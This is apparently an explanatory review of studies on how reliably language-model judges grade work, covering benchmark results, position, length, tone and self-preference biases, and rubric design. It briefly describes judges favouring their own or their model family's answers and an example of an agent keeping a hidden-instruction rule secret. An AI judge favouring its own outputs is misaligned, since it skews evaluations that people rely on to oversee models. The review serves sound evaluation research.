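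Later tests have therefore used a human label for each criterion, as OpenAI did for the graders of HealthBench and PaperBench. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test of this kind for long outputs. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an output with one yes/no criterion. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 items and logs of coding agents at work in the other 843. Reports average about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and logs about 49,400. Hired annotators and a separate internal group each labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

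Peng and colleagues scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that a judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. A judge that passes every criterion scores 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3% | 70.8% |
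| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best model judges did about as well as people. The final labels were probably based partly on labels from the people in the last row, which would inflate those people's scores somewhat. The test also covers only clear criteria, because the researchers removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One removed criterion asked for the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date.

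Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, was five points behind the best judge on reports but almost 19 points behind on logs. A judge that tests well on two-page memos may therefore do badly on a case file of several hundred pages.

When the judges were wrong, they often accepted partial evidence as enough or added demands that the criterion didn't contain. In one simplified example, a user asked a coding agent for a secret key, and the agent refused, citing a rule in its hidden instructions. The criterion required the agent not to reveal those instructions. The judge marked it as met because the agent had kept the key secret, even though it had told the user about the rule.

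*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if a response had followed one instruction, such as a required format or tone. The researchers started with 20,685 criteria and used language models to set most of the labels. Four models first judged each response against its whole checklist, and the researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then examined the remaining criteria in more detail. Those on which they now agreed form an easy set of 2,034. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the models' arguments and gave their own verdicts. The criteria on which these two agreed form a hard set of 1,452, and the researchers discarded the others.

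GPT-4o, which many researchers had used as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set but only 56.0% on the hard set, hardly better than guessing. o3 did best on the hard set, with 84.8%, though it had helped set the labels, which probably raised its score. These figures don't show how often judges err on a typical rubric, because the hard set makes up only about 7% of the original criteria and the researchers selected it by looking for disagreement. When two people labelled a sample of 160 items, they agreed with the models' labels on 85.0%. If the people were always right, a flawless judge would score only about 85% on this test, so small differences between the top scores are weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

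### One criterion per call, or the whole rubric

A judge can assess all 30 criteria in a single call or each one in a call of its own. Pan and colleagues tried both with two models, with and without reasons before the verdict. These were the balanced accuracies:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, reasons first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
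| One criterion per call, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion per call, reasons first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Judging each criterion in a separate call and giving reasons both helped a good deal, but the choice of items exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. The test included a criterion only if four models had disagreed about it while judging whole checklists, so it contains many items on which judging whole checklists is unreliable. The labels for the easy items also came from models that gave reasons and judged the criteria one at a time.

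Peng and colleagues found the same effect on coding logs without this problem. With four or five criteria in a call, all six judges they tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more. On research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. Rao and Callison-Burch worked with shorter texts, and their main findings were the same whether they judged criteria separately or together. Separate calls cost them about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging whole rubrics, far less than the increase in the number of calls would suggest.

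A study from the research organisation RAND seems to contradict this. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of prompting a judge to give a numerical score. They measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of 12% is about 0.6 of a point. These are the errors for GPT-4o:

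| Method | School essays | Responses to harmful requests | Biology answers | Logs of agents ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric in a single call | 11.9% | 10.5% | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| Rubric rewritten by a language model | 12.5% | 52.4% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Prompt tuned automatically on synthetic examples | 33.3% | 13.8% | 28.3% | 18.8% |
| Rubric split into new criteria by a language model | 15.5% | 19.6% | not tested | not tested |
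| Rubric items judged one at a time | not tested | not tested | 14.6% | 7.6% |

The simplest method did best on all four. Its error ranged from about 4% to 26% across the five models in the study. Dev and colleagues also report that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker graders. On the school essays, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric came closer to the experts than three administrative assistants did, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

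Splitting the rubric probably hurt because of how the researchers did it. The experts had graded the essays as a whole. A language model then wrote criteria to match the rubric, and software chose the weights using synthetic examples, so the weighted total may not measure the quality the experts had in mind. The biology questions already came with lists of items written by experts. Judging those items one at a time cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 26.3% to 15.5% and helped two other small models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. On the DNA logs, all five models did worse. All the models were fairly old, and none was a reasoning model.

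If the firm's rubric already consists of separate criteria, it makes sense to judge them separately, at least when the work is long. If the lawyers use one overall scale, the firm shouldn't let a model split it into criteria without checking the results against the lawyers' own scores. The firm should also check other changes to the prompt this way. When Peng and colleagues told judges to be strict, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding logs rose by 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2, though this test used only a fifth of the items.

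### Repeated votes and panels of judges

Peng and colleagues also tested majority votes over repeated runs of the same judge. Voting helped, mostly on coding logs, and three to five votes gave most of the benefit. A panel of different models might also correct errors that one judge makes every time, but only if the other models don't make them too.

Say three judges are each right on 85% of criteria. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

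0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94

The advantage shrinks as the judges share more of their errors:

| Errors of the three judges | Each judge is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | 94% |
| All wrong together on 10% of criteria, independent on the rest | 85% | 89% |
| Always on the same criteria | 85% | 85% |

In the second case, adding more judges of the same kind could never get the panel above 90%.

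Combining judges that work in different ways might avoid shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They compared it with cheaper LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on about 5,000 items from seven public benchmarks with human ratings. They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all.

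The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these items (96.0%). If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 50%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on comparable items. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's answer almost as often (94.8%). The LLM judges also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, compared with an expected rate of about 48%. A panel's middle verdict was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of its best member.

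Some of these errors may be faults in the labels. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 were on items with several human raters, and in 62 of those cases the raters had disagreed. Disagreement can't explain all the errors, because the judges also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

Peng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs. But they counted all errors, not just the most confident ones, and their criteria were clear yes/no questions. An overlap of 16% is also more than chance would produce. Take two judges that are each wrong on 10% of items, and define overlap as the errors they share divided by the errors that either makes. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be

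0.01 / 0.19 = 5%

So even these judges shared more errors than independent ones would, though a panel of them has a better chance of helping.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. Pan and colleagues had people label 506 items that tend to divide judges. Where four judges disagreed, the majority was right 69.5% of the time, while o3 alone was right 79.9% of the time. Where all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. The law firm could therefore accept unanimous verdicts and send the others to a lawyer. It should still have a lawyer review some of the unanimous ones, because all the judges can make the same error.

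### Approving a verdict is easier than giving one

Researchers can compare a language model judge with people in two ways. In blind labelling, the harder test for the judge, people grade the work without seeing the model's verdicts. In an endorsement test, they see the verdict first and say whether they accept it.

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) had five annotators review the verdicts of the judge that scored their research agent. The annotators read ten reports, along with the judge's scores and reasoning on 254 criteria, and marked 97.5% of the verdicts as reasonable. In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had three legal experts grade answers to Chinese legal questions independently. The experts' verdicts matched the judge's 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59.

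The two studies covered different work, but much of the gap probably comes from the different questions put to the human graders. Suppose a lawyer would give the bakery memo 3 out of 5 for its reasoning, and the judge gives it 4 with a sensible explanation. A blind test would count that as a disagreement, but in an endorsement test the lawyer may well call the 4 reasonable, and would probably have said the same of a 2 or a 3. The explanation also directs the lawyer to the passages that support the judge's score, so the lawyer may never notice what the judge missed.

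The annotators also rarely objected to the same criterion. Their 32 objections, out of 1,270 judgments, were spread over 29 criteria, so at least 26 of those criteria had only one objector out of five. Shi and colleagues report very high agreement among the annotators, 0.95 by Gwet's AC1, but this is mainly because the annotators approved nearly everything. A version of kappa for several raters, calculated from the same counts, is only between 0.02 and 0.07.

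This might mean that the judge made almost no clear errors, or that the annotators didn't look hard enough to find them. A simple test is to replace some verdicts with wrong ones, without telling the annotators, and count how many they catch. The law firm could run this test with its own lawyers. If they approve half of the planted errors, their approval of the real verdicts is only weak evidence that those verdicts are correct.

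### Why a judge can rank systems well and still misgrade a memo

Chen and colleagues built LexRubric, a benchmark with 649 legal questions and 12,337 criteria, which uses Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. They tested the judge on six AI models' answers to 50 questions. It disagreed with an expert on about one verdict in five, but it ranked 90% of the pairs of models in the same order as an expert did.

A ranking can be much more accurate than the verdicts behind it because errors in many verdicts partly cancel. Suppose that on every task, system A meets 14 of 20 criteria and system B meets 12. The judge gets each verdict wrong with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. On average it will give A

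14 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 12.4

criteria, and B 11.2. The errors shrink the gap from 2 criteria to 1.2, but A stays ahead on average. How reliably A comes out ahead depends on the number of tasks:

| Tasks | Chance that A scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 61% |
| 10 | about 92% |
| 50 | more than 99.9% |

With 50 tasks, the firm can be confident that A is better, but the judge still gets about four of the 20 verdicts on each memo wrong. One of those might be the verdict on the sale-of-business case, which should have stopped the memo from going to the client.

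Grading more tasks doesn't help if the judge's errors favour one system. Suppose A now meets 60% of the criteria and B meets 65%, and the judge recognises 80% of the met criteria for both. If A's confident style leads the judge to pass 40% of A's unmet criteria but 20% of B's, A's expected score is 64% and B's is 59%. The worse system wins, and grading more memos makes the wrong result look more certain. GDPval's automatic grader may have a similar problem, because it agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models.

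How well a judge ranks systems also depends on how much the systems differ in quality. Chen and colleagues had three judges besides Qwen3.6-27B grade all 18 models on the benchmark, and each put about 99% of the pairs in the same order as Qwen3.6-27B did. Much of this agreement was easy to reach, because four of the models scored below 18% and the other 14 scored above 56%. More than a third of the pairs (56 of 153) therefore paired a weak model with a strong one, and hardly any judge would get those wrong. At the top, two models were only 0.09 points apart.

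Interpretation is harder to grade than compliance with a checklist. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked five models to say in one sentence what a speaker meant in excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences, and people rated 60 of them. The rank correlation between Claude's and people's ratings of the five models was 0.60, which could easily be chance with so few models. Claude and the human raters put the same two models at the bottom, so Han and colleagues recommend using an LLM judge to eliminate weak models and people to choose among the rest.

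On single sentences, the judge was much less useful. It gave 59 of the 60 the top score for coherence. It also tended to reward sentences that stayed close to the speaker's words. When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated it 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the interviewer hadn't explicitly said so. In another case, a speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing long experience as an educator. The judge gave this sentence 5, while people gave it 2.22.

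The judge and the people disagreed partly because their instructions differed. The judge's instructions defined faithfulness as staying with the information provided, while people's instructions told them to look for the speaker's intended meaning. In the first case, the judge arguably applied its own criterion correctly. Before attributing such a result to an error by the model, the firm should check that the judge and the lawyers are using the same criterion.

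### When the human labels are weak

The studies differ in who supplied the standard and what those people saw:

| Study | Work graded | Where the standard came from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Research reports and coding logs | Two groups of people, working separately | Best judges: 94.7% and 89.4% balanced accuracy |
| Pan and colleagues | Responses to instructions | Mostly language models; people checked 160 labels | Best judge: 84.8% on the hard set |
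| Chen and colleagues | Legal answers | Three legal experts | 79.4% agreement, kappa 0.59 |
| Dev and colleagues | Essays, biology, safety tests | Experts' numerical scores | Average error of 4% to 26% with a single rubric |
| Han and colleagues | Interpretations of interviews | Three trained raters per sentence | Rank correlation of 0.60 over five models |
| Shi and colleagues | Research reports | Five people who saw the judge's verdicts | 97.5% approval |

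The percentages in the table measure different things, so they don't show which judge is best. Each result also depends on the quality of the human labels. Han and colleagues' raters had training and a written rubric, but the reliability of a single rater was only 0.49 to 0.55, so a judge that disagreed with one of them might easily have been right. Averaging three raters raised the reliability to between 0.74 and 0.78.

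Labels can also measure something other than what their name suggests. One dataset that Rao and Callison-Burch used contains human ratings of answers to everyday questions, some by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A rule based only on who wrote each answer matched the ratings 68.1% of the time. The three LLM judges, which read the answers, matched them 65.0% to 71.6% of the time, which was not significantly different. On another dataset, of chatbot replies, a rule that always gave the same ratings matched people's labels 60.0% of the time, more often than any of the three judges did. A judge could agree with such labels quite often without being able to tell good work from bad.

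The way researchers combine human ratings into labels can change the result. On a set of essays by learners of English, 46.8% of the average ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up to get the labels, which left the Decider's ratings almost half a level below the labels on average. Rounding down would have nearly eliminated this difference.

Jev and the three LLM judges graded these essays much more harshly than the human raters did. The human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the four judges put more than 4.2% there. The judges may have been too strict, but they also had only a rewritten rubric, while the human raters had the benchmark's own instructions. If the raters followed conventions that the rubric left out, such as overlooking minor slips, the judges may have applied the rubric correctly and still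 disagreed with the labels. To find out, the researchers would have to give the rewritten rubric to new human readers, or give the judges sample essays for each level.

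## Experiments that vary the rubric, the judge and the presentation of the work

When an LLM judge gives a memo 70 points, some of them may come from the wording of the rubric, the choice of judge, or the memo's place in the prompt. Comparing the judge with human labels shows how often it errs, but seldom why. To find a cause, the law firm can change one thing and grade the same memo again. If everything else stayed the same, that change caused any difference in the score.

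Judges also change their verdicts by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract this variation:

excess = share of verdicts that change after an edit − share that change when the same prompt is sent again

If swapping two memos changes 14 verdicts in 100 and repeating the original request changes 4, the order of the memos accounts for about 10 of those changes. The edit must also change only the feature being tested. A program can swap two memos without altering a word, but a language model told to make a memo sound angrier may also make it less clear.

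### Grading with and without an official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters once the judge has a rubric. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of the six combinations of model and effort level then graded every answer three times. The choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variance in scores, the answer being graded explained 95.6%, and the rest came from judges differing over particular answers. Two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores.

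The 0.2% means that no judge was much stricter than the others on average, but the judges still disagreed on individual answers. On questions with more detailed rubrics, the highest and lowest of an answer's six scores typically differed by about nine points out of 100. Some of the 95.6% reflects differences between questions, because an answer to an easy question gets a high score from every judge.

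Lin's rubrics contained the exam board's official answer wherever there was one. To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin had the judges regrade 12 of the questions with parts of it removed:

| What the judge received | Reliability of a single judge | Spread between the writers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
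| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

The last column is the median for the five questions on which the writers' scores clearly differed. Removing the criteria made almost no difference. When Lin removed the official answer too, scores rose by 7.4 points out of 100 and the judges diverged. They could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but on questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread fell to about a third.

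This is weak evidence about tasks that have no official answer. Only three of the 12 questions were writing tasks of that kind, and on essays the six writers' scores were within four points of each other whatever material the judges were given, even with a 26-level scale. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart, and Lin had no human marker to settle which. A legal memo is more like those essays than like the mathematics question.

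The firm can still include the settled parts of the answer in its criteria. A judge can check whether an answer "says that courts in this state may narrow an overbroad clause" without knowing the law, but would need to know it to apply the criterion "explains whether the court may narrow the clause." However, the judge can't determine how strong an argument is by checking it against such a fact.

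### Human-written and model-written rubrics

It also matters who writes the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Seven judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written rubric. Five of them show the pattern:

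| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human rubric than with their own. The researchers had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better answer often looks better too.

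The models' rubrics often missed what the request left out. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that made up a 3% rate. A model-written rubric for the bakery memo could fail in the same way if the client forgot to say which state the bakeries are in.

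Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% when it combined up to 32 rubrics it had generated, but reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria per request. A lawyer with little time may therefore improve grading more by writing two essential criteria than by editing a long generated list.

Even with human rubrics, the judges were wrong at least about 15% of the time. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. The firm can prevent this kind of mistake by having the judge mark each criterion and a program apply the rule that essential criteria must be met.

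Better methods of generating rubrics have helped a little. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The model then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. Rubrics written by GPT-5.1 in this way gave the better answer the higher score in 59.8% of the RubricBench pairs whose scores clearly differed. On four other benchmarks, their rankings of eight models' answers agreed only roughly with the rankings from experts' rubrics, with an average rank correlation of 0.43.

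Two experts' rubrics might not rank the answers the same way either, so it is hard to say how far 0.43 is from the best possible result. Much stronger models than GPT-5.1 have since appeared and may write better rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, which still takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

One model may also interpret a rubric differently from the model that wrote it. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, design criteria for several kinds of text and then apply them. When other models used Llama's criteria to score chatbot dialogue, their scores agreed well, with intraclass correlations of 0.73 to 0.81. For summaries of biomedical papers, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.19, so the scores were almost unrelated, even on a familiar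 criterion such as "accuracy".

Even with human-written criteria, the models' scores for the biomedical summaries correlated with people's scores at only −0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue. RubricBench shows that better criteria can help judges greatly, but these results suggest that criteria cannot replace knowledge of the subject. The models are old, and newer ones may know more about biomedicine.

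### Locking the rubric and requiring evidence

A judge that rereads the rubric for every text may interpret it differently each time. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure called RULERS, designed to prevent this. A language model turns the human rubric into a checklist once, and the software locks it so that the judge applies the same wording to every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text, and a program checks that evidence where it can. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-graded texts then converts the results to the human scale and matches the spread of human scores.

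Hong and colleagues then removed one part at a time. They measured agreement with people by quadratic weighted kappa, a form of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Procedure | Student essays | Summaries | English learners' essays | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct score | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
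| One direct score, adjusted to human scores | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Full RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RULERS without locking | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| RULERS without evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| RULERS without matching the spread | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Removing any one part lowered agreement on all four datasets. The average loss was 0.04 without locking, 0.03 without evidence and 0.06 without matching the spread. Many of the losses are no larger than their margin of error, so the parts' order of importance is uncertain.

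The last row probably understates the importance of the human-graded examples, because that version still used them to combine the checklist results. Adjusting the direct scores to human ones, with no other change, closed between a third and just over half of the gap to full RULERS. A firm with 200 graded memos can therefore get part of the benefit without building the rest of the system.

Evidence added the least to agreement, but it lets a lawyer check a verdict quickly. Agreement stayed fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reworded the source rubric or reversed the order of its criteria. However, the procedure preserves the rubric's faults along with its wording, so if the firm's rubric omits sale-of-business cases, the locked checklist will omit them too.

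### The order of two answers

The MT-Bench study of 2023 described three biases in language-model judges that researchers have measured ever since. The judges tended to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers they had written themselves.

The effect of position has become much weaker in recent models. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the older judge GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, also an older judge. For five language models from 2026, it changed at most 6. But the effect remains in models such as Jev, which return probabilities without writing text. All eight that they tested showed position bias, the worst on 24 verdicts in 100.

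The size and even the direction of position bias can depend on the task. Norman and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on chatbot answers and found that it chose the answer in a given position only 4 percentage points more or less often than it should have. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model picked the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, choosing the second position in 794 of them. GPT-4o-mini also leaned heavily towards the second summary in that study, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The prompts also differed, so the task may not be the only cause.

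In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models decided legal cases after reading arguments for both parties. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments revealed a significant bias in eight of the models.

Some published figures for how often a swap flips the verdict may be too high because of how researchers read the verdict. To save money, they sometimes take it from the judge's first word, even when the judge would not have started its reply with a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 such cases in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. The verdict flipped after a swap in 89.7% of them with this shortcut, but in 47.5% when the judge wrote its full reply.

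The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the scores. Suppose that memo B deserves 72 points and memo A 70, but the judge adds 3 points to whichever memo it sees first:

| | Memo A | Memo B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 70 | 72 | B |
| A shown first | 73 | 72 | A |
| B shown first | 70 | 75 | B |
| Average of both orders | 71.5 | 73.5 | B |

Each memo gets the 3 points once, so averaging raises both scores by 1.5 and B keeps its lead of 2. This works only if the bonus is the same for both memos. If the judge added 7 points to A but only 1 to B when each came first, the averages would be 73.5 for A and 72.5 for B, and A would win.

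If the judge only names a winner, the firm can treat a verdict that flips when the answers are swapped as a tie, or send the pair to a lawyer. But a verdict that stays the same may still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared answers to questions with known solutions. On pairs where swapping the answers didn't change the verdict, the judges were right only 60% to 69% of the time. On pairs where the verdict flipped, 47% to 51% of the original verdicts were right, which is close to the expected half because exactly one of two opposite verdicts can be right.

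### When a preference for length is a bias

A judge that gives longer memos higher scores may be right to do so, and is biased only when it rewards extra length that adds no quality. The bakery memo improves if a lawyer adds two paragraphs on why a case about the sale of a business does not apply, but not if the two paragraphs just repeat the facts.

Lin's exam answers show how easily one can confuse the two. Among the answers to a typical question, length and score had a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge, which looks like a strong bias. Yet Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's but received nearly the same average score. Lin's explanation is that longer answers to the same question tended to cover more of what the rubric asked for, while Sonnet 5's wordier style did not in itself raise its scores.

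*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by adding filler to some answers and cutting useful content from others. A judge that rewards only length would prefer the longer version in both cases, while a good judge would prefer the complete answer to the cut one but would not prefer the padded answer to the original. The Claude model in the test came closest to the good judge, preferring the complete answer to the cut one 96% of the time and slightly favouring answers without filler.

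Newer judges may even do the opposite. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five language models from 2026 marked answers down for padding and often rejected a better answer once it was padded. This isn't clearly a bias, because the two answers in that test were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, so padding the clearer one may have made it worse.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, though they used a single prompt and caution that a different one could change the result. Length can also sway people, as it may have swayed the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. The simplest precaution is to give every system the same page limit.

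### Tone, endorsements and the wording of the prompt

Tone had the largest effect in the experiments by Lukassen and colleagues. A typical model of Jev's kind chose the better answer 99% of the time, but this fell to 42% when only that answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Language models from 2026 were affected in much the same way.

It is unclear how much of this is bias, because GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the answers and may have made some of them less clear. Certain rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, as one would expect if some rewrites had made the answer worse. Finding out would require people to grade the rewritten answers.

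Judges may also follow other people's opinions. A sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer had little effect on the 2026 language models, but it swayed five of the eight models of Jev's kind. It changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 26 and 27 in 100 for two decision models built on it. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) also found that praise from a reader or an earlier judge raised scores in every model it tested. Changing the texts' labels or the stated author moved scores by less than 2 percentage points. The firm should therefore remove a partner's comments from a memo before sending it to a judge.

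The order in which the prompt lists the criteria can change scores too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had judges score several criteria in one call and shuffled the order of the criteria. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and it moved a criterion's average score by as much as 0.80 points. The firm can judge each criterion in a separate call, or average the scores from several orders.

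Rewording the instructions has less predictable effects. As the previous section described, telling judges to be strict made one model more accurate and another less accurate. The firm can test a few equally reasonable wordings on memos that lawyers have graded, but it should then choose one and, as with the rubric, leave it unchanged while comparing systems.

### Self-preference

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore looks at cases in which the judge's own answer is the worse one, then replaces that answer with a similarly bad one from a model of comparable ability. If a judge wrongly prefers its own bad answers 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, 5 percentage points are self-preference and the other 35 are ordinary mistakes.

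*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can verify, so wrong verdicts could be identified. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it (a relative increase, such as from 10% to 15%). On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which could easily change the order of the best models.

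Lin found no self-preference in the exam study. Each judge model gave its own answers about the same average score as it gave the other model's. The official answers may have reduced this bias, and a study of only two models can't rule it out in general.

Hiding who wrote each answer does little to stop model judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly weakened this preference. It persisted in seven of eight judges when the researchers removed the rubric, so it was not simply a result of their own answers fitting the criteria.

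Some changes to the grading procedure reduce self-preference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), scoring separate dimensions of quality instead of one overall verdict reduced it by 31.5% on average. Pombal and colleagues found that using a panel of judges also reduces self-preference but does not eliminate it. For example, if one of three judges adds 9 points to memos from its own model family and the other two add nothing, the panel's average still favours that family by 3 points.

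A better solution is to use a judge from a different model family than any of the systems under comparison. Another model from the same company is not enough, because judges in the medical study favoured answers from their own family about as much as their own answers. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval may have had this bias, so a company that grades its own systems should check for it.

### Changes that should alter the score

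Most of the experiments on presentation test whether a score stays the same when something irrelevant changes. If swapping the order of two memos changes the winner, something is wrong with the judge. But a stable verdict does not show that the judge is measuring quality, because a judge that gave every memo 70 points would pass all of these tests.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criteria, much like changing "recommends going to court quickly" to "recommends against going to court quickly". The verdict should usually reverse too, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama, two families of open models. A memo that says nothing about going to court meets neither version, so in that case the verdict should stay the same. But unless most answers were silent in this way, the judges were largely ignoring what the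 criteria said.

The firm can run a similar test by damaging a good memo. It might delete the paragraph that answers the other side's argument, or add a case that does not support the point, and check whether the judge marks the right criterion as unmet. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* paired the two kinds of test, and the judges it tested did far better at ignoring surface edits than at noticing edits that altered a claim. Passing both kinds of test is good evidence only about the faults the firm thought to plant, and real faults may be harder to spot.

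These experiments also do not show how often a bias affects real grades. Few lawyers write memos in a fearful tone, so even a judge's strong reaction to that tone may never matter to the firm. A small order effect can matter more, because one memo has to come first in every comparison.

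## Grading arguments and research proposals

If someone sues over a non-compete clause, a court will eventually rule on it, and a maintainer who doubts a patch can run it. Some work can't be tested like this for years, if ever. Philosophical arguments are the clearest example, and much AI safety research is similar because it concerns how future AI systems might behave. For now, expert opinion is the only standard for grading such work.

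This matters because many researchers hope that AI will do part of the safety research. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) expect that once models match experts at this work, they may produce far more of it than people do unaided. Nobody could check it all closely. People can't safely rely on the models' conclusions unless someone can tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones. Without that ability, it is also harder to train the models, because training depends on reliable feedback.

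### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

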